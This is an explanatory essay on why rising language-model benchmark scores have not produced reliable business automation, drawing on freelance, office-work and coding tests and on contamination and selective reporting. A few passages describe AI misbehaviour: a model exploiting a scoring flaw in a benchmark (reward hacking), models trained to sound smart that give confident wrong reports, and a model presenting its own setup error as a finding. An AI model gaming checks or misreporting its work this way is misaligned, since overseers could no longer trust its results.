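# Why benchmark gains in language models fail to become reliable production automation

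## The claim, its origin and the terms it needs

Language models are programs trained on large bodies of text that can answer questions, write code and operate other software. The companies that build them announce each release with scores on standard tests, and by late 2026 many scores are very high. Businesses that hand routine work to the same models get less consistent results. People have argued about why since at least March 2025, when the founder of a small security company wrote that rising scores had stopped translating into improvements in his product.

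Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, solved 88% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the same model's automation rate on freelance projects at 15.8%, meaning that human evaluators judged its work at least as good as a paid professional's on that share of projects. Models also fail at much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam*, by the Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, then shows a picture of coffee mugs in which several models miscount the mugs without steam.

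Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, includes a worked example of office work in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. A message announces that the company has closed the Meridian Corp deal and asks for someone to mark it as won and notify the right team. The customer database holds three deals with nearly the same name. The sheets for exchange rates and customer tiers each have an old row and a newer one. The rule about who gets the notice is in an email in the inbox. That email also requires an alert to a second team if the customer has a serious support case open, and the open case is filed under the parent company's account. The only arithmetic is multiplying €120,000 by 1.30. A grading program then checks six facts about the records and mailboxes, including the absence of three emails, and the task fails if any check fails.

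The best model on sales tasks like this one, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, completes 59% of them. Across the six business functions Zapier tests, the top score ranges from 43% in human resources, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads, to 68% in both marketing and operations.

The word "ordinary" needs some care here because *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a test built for Zapier, started from workflows that had drawn negative feedback from customers. Shepard and Salimans then deliberately made the easy ones harder by adding irrelevant data, misleading near-duplicates and policies that override the obvious choice. They also wrote a set of tasks with simple, explicit instructions, on which even Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 97%. Scores change quickly, but when the paper was published in April 2026, the best model scored 9.9% on the full test.

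### Benchmark, agent, harness, production automation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An exam-style benchmark, such as FrontierMath, consists of self-contained questions or puzzles whose answers are quick to check. The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. Zapier gives credit for a task only if every check passes. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has its own version, *AutomationBench-AA*, which counts the share of each task's objectives that the model completes and gives nothing for a task in which the model does something forbidden. Gemini 4 Neon scores 79.3% under Artificial Analysis' rule, whereas no model gets past 68% in any business function under Zapier's stricter one.

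An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as files, browsers and databases. The software that gives the model tools and context and sets its limits is called the harness, or scaffold. AutomationBench uses a minimal harness, with one tool for searching descriptions of about 500 operations in 47 simulated applications, another for carrying out an operation, and a limit of 50 steps. Shepard and Salimans found that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9.6% of tasks with this harness, and 14.3% when they gave it only the tools each task required. The model was the same in both runs, so an agent's score reflects both the model and the harness.

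Production automation means that software repeatedly does a real business task and its output is used without a person redoing or fully checking it. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A model that drafts replies for a clerk to correct may save the clerk an hour a day, but the firm has not automated the task in this sense.

People who argue about the gap often conflate ability, reliability and economic impact. Ability is what a model can do at all. Researchers estimate it with pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, or with pass@1, the average share it solves in a single attempt. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs. One strict measure of consistency is pass^k, the share of tasks a model solves in all k attempts.

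These measures can differ widely for the same model. A hypothetical model with a 75% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 75%. The probability that it fails a task on all four of four attempts is 0.25⁴, so its pass@4 is 99.6%. The probability that it succeeds on all four is 0.75⁴, so its pass^4 is about 32%. A developer could truthfully advertise the pass@4 score to a payroll department, which would care about pass^4 instead.

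Economic impact is the effect on output, costs and jobs when organisations use a system. Even a reliable system has no impact if no organisation uses it, and impact depends on prices, law and habit as well as on the model.

### Valentine's post

The security founder was Dean Valentine (2025), who published *On Recent AI Model Progress* on his company's blog on 24 March. He and three friends had been working since June 2024 on a tool that scans large bodies of code for security flaws. They hoped it would replace much of the work of penetration testers, specialists whom firms hire to attack their own software. Parts of the service first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, swapping the models alone pushed the company's internal tests towards saturation, the point at which scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones. The tool made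 fewer basic mistakes, and it described flaws and estimated their severity better.

After that the product stopped gaining much from new models, while public scores kept climbing. The next version of Sonnet brought a minor improvement and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a smaller one. Nothing else the company tried, including OpenAI's new reasoning models, made a significant difference to its internal tests or to its developers' success in finding new bugs. Reasoning models spend extra computation on a problem before answering. The scanner improved a lot from August 2024 onwards, but Valentine credited ordinary engineering.

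He wondered at first whether his own design was to blame. But when he talked to other founders of AI start-ups from Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, most of them described the same pattern in different industries: a new model comes out, its benchmarks look good, and its performance in the product is mediocre. He concluded that the laboratories' reported gains did not reflect economic usefulness or generality. Romero (2025) recounts in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* that the piece went viral after Valentine reposted it on the forum LessWrong under a blunter title, which Romero's own headline echoes.

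This evidence is thin. It consists of one firm's private tests, for which Valentine published no scores or task counts, and conversations with founders he happened to know. A test on which models already score near the maximum cannot show much further progress. A harness tuned for one model may also limit the next model's performance. In the LessWrong discussion, *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, a commenter who worked on the same security problem confirmed the pattern, but could not tell whether OpenAI's reasoning models lacked the ability or just needed different prompts.

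Still, Valentine's report deserves some weight. He had a daily, practical reason to notice any improvement, and he feared that reporting none would reflect badly on his team. His field was also a fair place to look for improvement. Finding flaws in a real application means navigating more code than a model can take in at once, working out what the application should protect, and understanding it well enough to see where that protection fails. Almost no public benchmark covered this work, so developers could hardly have targeted it.

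Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who ran evaluations at OpenAI, proposed replacing "bullshit" with "narrow". The commenter saw overwhelming gains in mathematics and tightly scoped coding, but weaker public evidence of gains on broad, fuzzy tasks. This version of Valentine's claim is easier to defend, and it leaves open how far narrow gains carry over to other work.

Within a year of the post, the evidence in his own field had changed. In February 2026, the security writer Schneier (2026) drew attention to rapid progress on flaws that defenders do not yet know about, in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days*. The same month, the programmer Willison (2026) passed on a former vulnerability researcher's advice not to bet against language models in this work.

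### Five candidate explanations

Valentine considered three explanations. One was that the laboratories cheat by training models on the test answers. He guessed that this was partly true, but a Google DeepMind employee denied that Google DeepMind did it.

Another was that benchmarks do not track usefulness. If a person scores 160 on Raven's matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, he argued, you can reasonably guess that they earn more than average and are in better health, because the score correlates with many other things among people. But people do not train for the test, and the human brain did not evolve to pass it. Developers can design and train a model for the test, and its score may then be much less informative about anything else. He complained that nearly all benchmarks looked like standardized tests, with each problem short enough to read and solve in a few hundred tokens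 (the word fragments that models process). They left out abilities such as recalling something from half an hour earlier. He planned to judge later models by longer tasks, including a public experiment in which Claude plays a Pokémon video game.

His remaining explanation was that the models are capable enough but training has taught them to sound smart. His scanner kept reporting harmless code as dangerous even after instructions to leave such cases out. Valentine considered this a minor nuisance in a chat, where a person can ignore the answer. It does real damage in a larger system, where one model's output becomes the next step's input. He warned that smarter models might fix the problem or only make it harder to detect.

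Later work adds that models can be inconsistent between runs. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 elementary questions. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly in a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every attempt. The questions were single exchanges with no tools, so the result shows that the inconsistency exists but does not measure how much office work it spoils.

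The last candidate explanation is slow adoption, meaning that the models can do the work but organisations have not yet rearranged themselves to use them. A consultant in the LessWrong discussion wrote in 2025 that language models could automate about half of what the firm did, for $50 per person per month. The consultant also thought most tasks were not worth trying to automate from end to end, because new releases kept changing what was possible. Slow adoption could explain a small effect on the economy, but not a failure on the Meridian task, where the agent's result does not depend on an organisation.

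All five could be partly true at once, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Laboratories cheat | Scores fall when testers write new questions and keep them private |
| Benchmarks omit what makes work hard | Scores hold up on new exam questions and fall on realistic tasks |
| Training rewards sounding smart | Wrong outputs look polished and come with confident reports |
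| Models are unreliable between runs | pass@k is high and pass^k much lower on the same tasks |
| Organisations adopt slowly | Agents do well on realistic tasks and firms still leave them unused |

### The wager on Humanity's Last Exam

Valentine also offered to bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam would still be "unemployable as a software engineer". Epoch AI describes the exam as having 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Its creators wanted a test that models would not quickly max out. Like Valentine, they did not expect it to measure fitness for a job. Scale Labs, part of the company that helped create the exam, cautions that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research autonomously.

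The exam looked far from saturated at the time. On 1 April 2025 the best score in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) was 18.57%. By June 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a model closely related to Fable 5, had scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to a table in R&D World (2026) based on the developers' own figures. In August the best score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* was 55.5%, for Fable 5. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm has since moved the original exam to its list of legacy tests and now uses a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. None of these scores on the original exam is close to saturation, so they don't settle the bet.

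Coding scores have risen faster than exam scores. In the R&D World table, Mythos 5 scores 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software projects, and 80.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. On APEX-SWE, which includes building and connecting whole systems, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a pass@1 of 65.5% for Fable 5 and 45.3% for the runner-up. Employers need more from a model than passing benchmarks. But the bet was about a model that had mastered the exam and could not yet do the engineering, and Mythos 5 is closer to the opposite. It solves most of the SWE-bench tasks but, without tools, gets about two in five of the exam questions wrong.

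## How exam scores compare with results on paid work

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores close to the maximum on some of the tests that laboratories advertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where Fable 5 had scored 88% in June, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On AutomationBench, the test that includes the Meridian task, GPT-6 Astra completed 41.4% of tasks, a record according to a Zapier announcement reprinted in EChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also gave the model tasks from its staff's work. The model met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

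These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from another does not give the size of the gap. FrontierMath counts correct answers, AutomationBench counts tasks on which every check passes, and Epoch counts individual requirements. They do show that a model can be close to perfect on one kind of test while producing little that an employer could use without changes.

Mathematics is the extreme case. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and has separate versions for particular subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

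Software scores also drop when the code comes from a working business. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from other firms and set ten tasks involving work such as billing, tax and moving customers between systems. Fable 5.1 did best, resolving 38.8%, while Mythos 5 had already reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in June. With so few tasks, though, another ten might have given quite a different score.

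### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gives models jobs that somebody has already paid for, to test whether they can do paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI built the index. To assemble the projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of old work. After adding projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

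Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project (median 11.5 hours), and the median price was $200. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one of the ten public projects, which calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, all made from photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Another public project, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, took 30 hours.

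An agent receives the brief and the files, and has to deliver finished work without asking questions or getting comments on a draft. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and judge it unacceptable to a reasonable client, as good as the professional's, or better. Either of the last two verdicts counts towards the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but dropped it because a design could satisfy the items and still look unprofessional.

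Evaluators reportedly agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because almost all the AI attempts failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. Outsiders can't easily check the judgements, since 230 of the projects are kept private so that they don't end up in training data. Epoch AI rates the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info" in its catalogue of benchmarks.

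The best agent at launch, in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 held the record with ten projects. In July, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 15 projects (6.3%), Opus 4.8 on 20 (8.3%) and Fable 5 on 38 (15.8%).

Chance plays some part in numbers this small. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 5% for the launch result and from about 12% to 21% for Fable 5. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall rise. But the difference between six successes and ten could be due to chance, so the order of the models before July may mean very little.

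Some reports give Fable 5 a slightly higher score. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both report 16.1%. The Decoder explains that evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 of them, its score would have been 14.6%. The 16.1% figure fits 35 successes out of 218 and the current one fits 38 out of 240, so the evaluators seem to have finished the set later and accepted three more projects.

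A more serious complication is that the harness improved along with the models. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. In July, agents had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor if the task needed one. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the harnesses that those companies sell to programmers. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent in the role of a demanding client, which opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back for changes until it accepts the work or the budget runs out.

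That budget was $50 per project for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The $150 limit is three-quarters of the median cost of having a person do the project.

The July results do not include an older model in the new harness, so the effects of the models and the harness cannot be cleanly separated. A substantial part of the gain probably came from the models, based on two limited comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the testers had lengthened the time limit and installed more software. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the critic, yet Fable 5 succeeded on nearly twice as many projects. Fable 5's larger budget may have helped, although the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. The conclusion would be wrong if the critic suited one model much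 better than the other.

One brief in the July update asks for a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and realistic images of it in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. In a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care firm, the newer models produced smoother animation that followed the voiceover more closely. But the Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables and says that a client would accept none of them as finished work.

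The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so 15.8% is also not the share of all remote work that Fable 5 can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and projects that require dealing with other people. They also left out work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end development (the programming behind a website that visitors never see). The index is probably easier than real freelancing because it leaves out contact with clients, though the lack of back-end development probably makes it harder for models, which are relatively good at code.

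### Eleven tasks from Epoch's own work

In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed picking tasks that people regularly do at work, testing how well AI does them, and testing again as models improve. He tried this with his own job in February 2026. The agents failed every task, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

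Hong and colleagues expanded the experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports, published in October. The 11 tasks cover five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, then made one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch scored the output against a rubric listing the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

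These results do not mean that the models do about two-thirds of the job, as one of the tasks shows. In a pilot experiment on other language models, GPT-6 Astra had to choose a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce in each run. It set the budget too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra treated these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up, raised the limit and started again.

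A report like this can earn points for working code or a clear layout. But its main conclusion is false, and a reader who sees only the write-up may not notice. Someone at Epoch has to spot the empty runs, work out the cause, repeat the experiment and rewrite the findings. After that work, Epoch has saved much less than 65% of the labour, and perhaps none.

Hong and colleagues also suspect that the models earn their points on the easier requirements. For example, the models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run. They do better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

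The same percentage can describe a much better result. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) covers an MIT study that rated AI output on a scale from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning that the work was usable without edits. In late 2025, models reached a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, while none of the tasks at Epoch produced usable work. The MIT results also depended heavily on the standard, since the chance of producing "superior" work, a 9, never exceeded 50%.

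Epoch's result is a little harsher because the researchers had removed a basic chart task that Fable 5.1 could already do. Eleven tasks from one research institute are also a narrow sample of office work. Still, the evaluators were judging work they do themselves and would have had to put their names to.

Newer models also fall short on paid work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports November tests of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the standard for employees, even though the first two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

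### GDPval, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

Results on OpenAI's GDPval are far more favourable. OpenAI picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a customer's request and a price spreadsheet, while following certain World Health Organization standards. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

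In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's and pick the one they prefer, or declare a tie. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, so it won or tied 74%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win or tie 57%. By this measure, the model was already ahead of the professionals, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

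However, graders' preferences don't establish whether a firm would use the work, since they may reject a usable document or prefer one with a mistake that makes it worthless. According to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, human graders agreed on the better piece of work only about 70% of the time, and 2.7% of the AI's losses involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. A firm might accept slightly duller reports to avoid such errors.

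APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, the company behind APEX-SWE. Its 480 tasks represent work done by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and each takes a professional about two hours. One task is to calculate what shareholders would receive if a company converted into a real estate investment trust. The agent has to find the relevant documents in a file system that also holds duplicates, unfinished work and documents about unrelated companies. A language model then checks the answer against a list of facts. In February, Opus 4.6 had the top score of 30%. Mercor's contributors had used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how different this made them from ordinary work.

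Agents' Last Exam, like GDPval, is meant to cover many parts of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to how the fields in both tests were chosen, which they say was either by share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations. They argue that AI affects some fields much more than others and that many tasks can't justify the price of a top model. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on their own test, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection is a sensible way to follow the most capable models, but it leaves out much of the routine work that businesses would like to automate.

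| Test | Source of the tasks | Average human time | Grading | Top score and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | 29 hours | People judge whether a client would accept the work | 15.8%, July 2026 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's own work | Not stated | Rubric based on the standard for staff | 65% of requirements, October 2026 |
| GDPval | Written by experts | 7 hours | Experts choose between two pieces of work | 74% wins and ties, February 2026 |
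| APEX-Agents | Written by professionals | 2 hours | A model checks facts against a rubric | 30%, February 2026 |

### Why GDPval looks nearly solved

Task length does not seem to explain the difference in scores between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, although the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people about four times as long. Models scored lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three. Within the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on the projects that took people longer.

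Differences in grading and in the tidiness of the tasks do not explain much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index either. Both tests have people compare the AI's work with a professional's, and both headline figures count AI work that is as good as the professional's as a success. Both also supply the necessary information at the start, without the irrelevant files included in APEX-Agents.

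The kind of output better explains the difference in results. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, and the agent usually delivers a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index is weighted heavily towards video, 3D models, product design and other visual media, because Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that evaluators could inspect on screen. Language models are generally weaker with images and sound than with text. They also have to operate design software, which is hard for them.

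Mazeika and colleagues defend their selection by arguing that earlier tests concentrated on software, research and writing, while the freelance market is much more varied. That is a fair point about freelancing, but an accounts department learns little from a model's inability to animate earbuds.

Weak harnesses made the visual projects even harder. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux desktop that the early agents used, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives. Another early harness steered agents towards Veo 3, a separate video generator that handled written text poorly, and their work had the same flaw. Brand and Burnham suspected that the APEX-Agents harness also held models back, because it offered 79 special-purpose tools when a model might have done better just writing code.

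The July harness dealt with some of these complaints, and models have since become better at operating software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% and takes about 75 minutes. The July update to the Remote Labor Index did not include either of these models, or Fable 5.1 or 5.2. The 15.8% therefore probably understates what the best agents could do on the same projects by the end of the year.

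Visual media cannot explain the whole gap. AutomationBench includes no animation or 3D design, yet the leading models still fail many of its tasks. Most of Epoch's tasks are research and data work, and the models did not complete those to Epoch's standard either. The Remote Labor Index probably understates how well models do office work, while GDPval overstates how close they are to replacing office workers. Brand and Burnham expected that even if models scored almost perfectly on these tests, people would delegate and check more of their work, but whole jobs would not be automated.

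### How fast the gap is closing

The quickest progress has been on routine work in business software. The best score on AutomationBench was 9.9% in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 28.8%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September, about four times the April score. Zapier scores only the data an agent leaves behind, not its written reply, so more persuasive descriptions of the work can't explain the gains.

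New models have improved greatly on AutomationBench, which tests the kind of task a business might want to hand over. This is some evidence against Valentine's complaint that new models barely improved his product. But AutomationBench is a simulation with a public leaderboard, and developers may aim at it as they do at other benchmarks.

In a test of longer stretches of office work, the leading models had similar results, but most others did much worse. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on 18 models that worked simulated nine-hour days under an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the models stayed below 20%. What a firm can automate may therefore depend heavily on whether it pays for one of the top few models.

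Scores on freelance projects started from a lower base. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold, doubling about every three months, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 84.2%. The growth rate is useful for forecasting the next few years, while the failure rate is more relevant to a client commissioning a project now, since about five in six projects would have failed.

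Progress is hardest to see in Epoch's results. The models failed all of Ho's tasks in February. In October they met 65% of the requirements on a different and larger set, but still produced nothing that Epoch would accept unchanged. Pass-or-fail grading can hide a lot of improvement. Mazeika and colleagues had the same problem in 2025, when hardly any agent produced acceptable work. They had evaluators compare the agents' failed attempts with one another, and found steady improvement in work that a client would still reject.

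Hong and colleagues expect one task after another to cross the threshold as models improve, and they expect a much larger economic effect once that happens. They may well be right, and the chart task has already crossed it. But if models have been meeting the easier requirements first, as Hong and colleagues suspect, meeting the remaining 35% will take more than half as much progress as models have already made.

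## Ways a benchmark score can overstate ability

Inflated exam scores may explain some of the gap between models' scores and their performance at paid work. A model can gain points on a benchmark without getting better at the work the benchmark represents. Most of the known ways to gain such points do not require dishonesty, although Valentine suspected the laboratories of cheating.

### Leaked answers and near-copies

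The most direct way a benchmark score can overstate ability is contamination, in which test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The benchmark is especially exposed to contamination because the original programmers' fixes are public and many developers train models on the same projects.

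According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the first warning came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called edit_only, which its description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django, the web framework, had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

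OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to find a prompt that worked. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so a separate model checked the worst cases for this, and people reviewed the published examples. The results show that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI published only examples, not a count, so we can't tell how many points the models gained as a result.

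Near-copies of test questions in the training data can also raise scores, and a filter for exact matches will miss them. One way to detect the effect is to rank test questions by how closely they resemble the training data, then compare scores on the most and least similar. Riddell, Ni and Cohan did this in 2024 for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the gap they found as 32% to 62.5%. Near-copies probably don't account for the whole gap, because exercises with many lookalikes online tend to be the standard ones, which are also easier.

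A developer could keep every test question out of its training data and still end up with a score that is a poor guide to how well its model does other work. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks hardly improved.

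### Tuning and selective reporting

Developers also make many small choices, such as which data to add or which prompt to use, by checking what raises the score on a familiar benchmark. Each choice may be sensible, but after enough of them the model fits that benchmark better than it fits the work. Testers can check for this by writing a new version of the benchmark and seeing which models' scores drop the most.

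In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tested six models on the old and new versions of its benchmark. Scores on the old version were close, ranging from 47.0% to 54.6%. On the new one, Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Muse Wonder 1.0 fell from 47.0% to 24.3% and SWE-2 from 50.0% to 23.9%. This is what we would expect if some models had been tuned to the old version more than others. But the new tasks are also harder, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, and a harder test can reveal differences between models that an easier one misses.

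Developers can also tune the harness. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone shifted SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that laboratories often publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools. The figures published in early September seemed to put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1, but Marie did not believe this ranking.

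A company can also test several versions in private and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues sampled Chatbot Arena contests from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models from Meta, which had not yet released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The Arena allowed a few companies to test models privately without requiring them to publish the other scores.

When a company tests two or more versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score overstates the model's strength on average, even if the versions are identical. Each score includes some random error because only a limited number of people vote, and the company picks the version that was luckiest with its voters when it chooses the highest score.

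Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck, but a company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the other. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

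Part of the gain from testing different versions is real, since the company may release a better model as a result. But it is unfair to compare its score with that of a rival that could submit only once. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, so they had a conflict of interest. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because it does not depend on whose models they were.

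Companies can also choose which whole benchmarks to highlight. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) points out that developers now establish how good their models are largely through press releases and company blogs rather than peer-reviewed papers. Some of the benchmarks they report are their own. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, but gave no results for competitors and did not say what the benchmark contained.

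Finally, the scoring program may award points to answers that don't solve the task. Testers can find such flaws by submitting an empty or useless answer, or by reading the full record of a run that scored surprisingly well. Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that GPT-6 Astra found "a creative way to break" a board-game benchmark at Epoch. A model can also learn to exploit such flaws during training, which is one form of reward hacking.

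### The accusation of cheating

Valentine based his argument that AI labs cheat deliberately mostly on incentives. High scores attract investors and staff, and he knew of nobody who had faced a fraud case for training on a test and reporting the result. Nearly all the benchmarks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements had public test data, so cheating would have been easy.

In the LessWrong discussion, a Google DeepMind employee replied by expressing confidence that the company tried hard to keep test data out of training. The employee had read the company's documentation and talked to the lead engineer and executives after people accused the company of training on test data the year before. They made the accusation after someone detected a canary string, a unique piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can filter them out. The company could not guarantee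 that it would exclude everything, because papers and blog posts quote test questions without including the string.

The same employee admitted that teams "hill climb on notable benchmarks", meaning they keep adjusting a model to raise its score. The employee thought this had probably caused some overfitting, especially to Chatbot Arena, and not only at Google. An employee has a reason to defend the company, but the admission makes the denial more believable. It also suggests that tuning was a bigger problem than stolen answers, at least at this laboratory.

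Another commenter pointed to some independent evidence from a private test run by the search company Kagi, which keeps its questions offline. In one question, the model must name the capital of Finland, but answer "Oslo" if the name begins with H. In February 2025, Kagi's ranking was similar to the public ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53.2% and its predecessor 43.5%, although Valentine had seen very little improvement between the two in his product.

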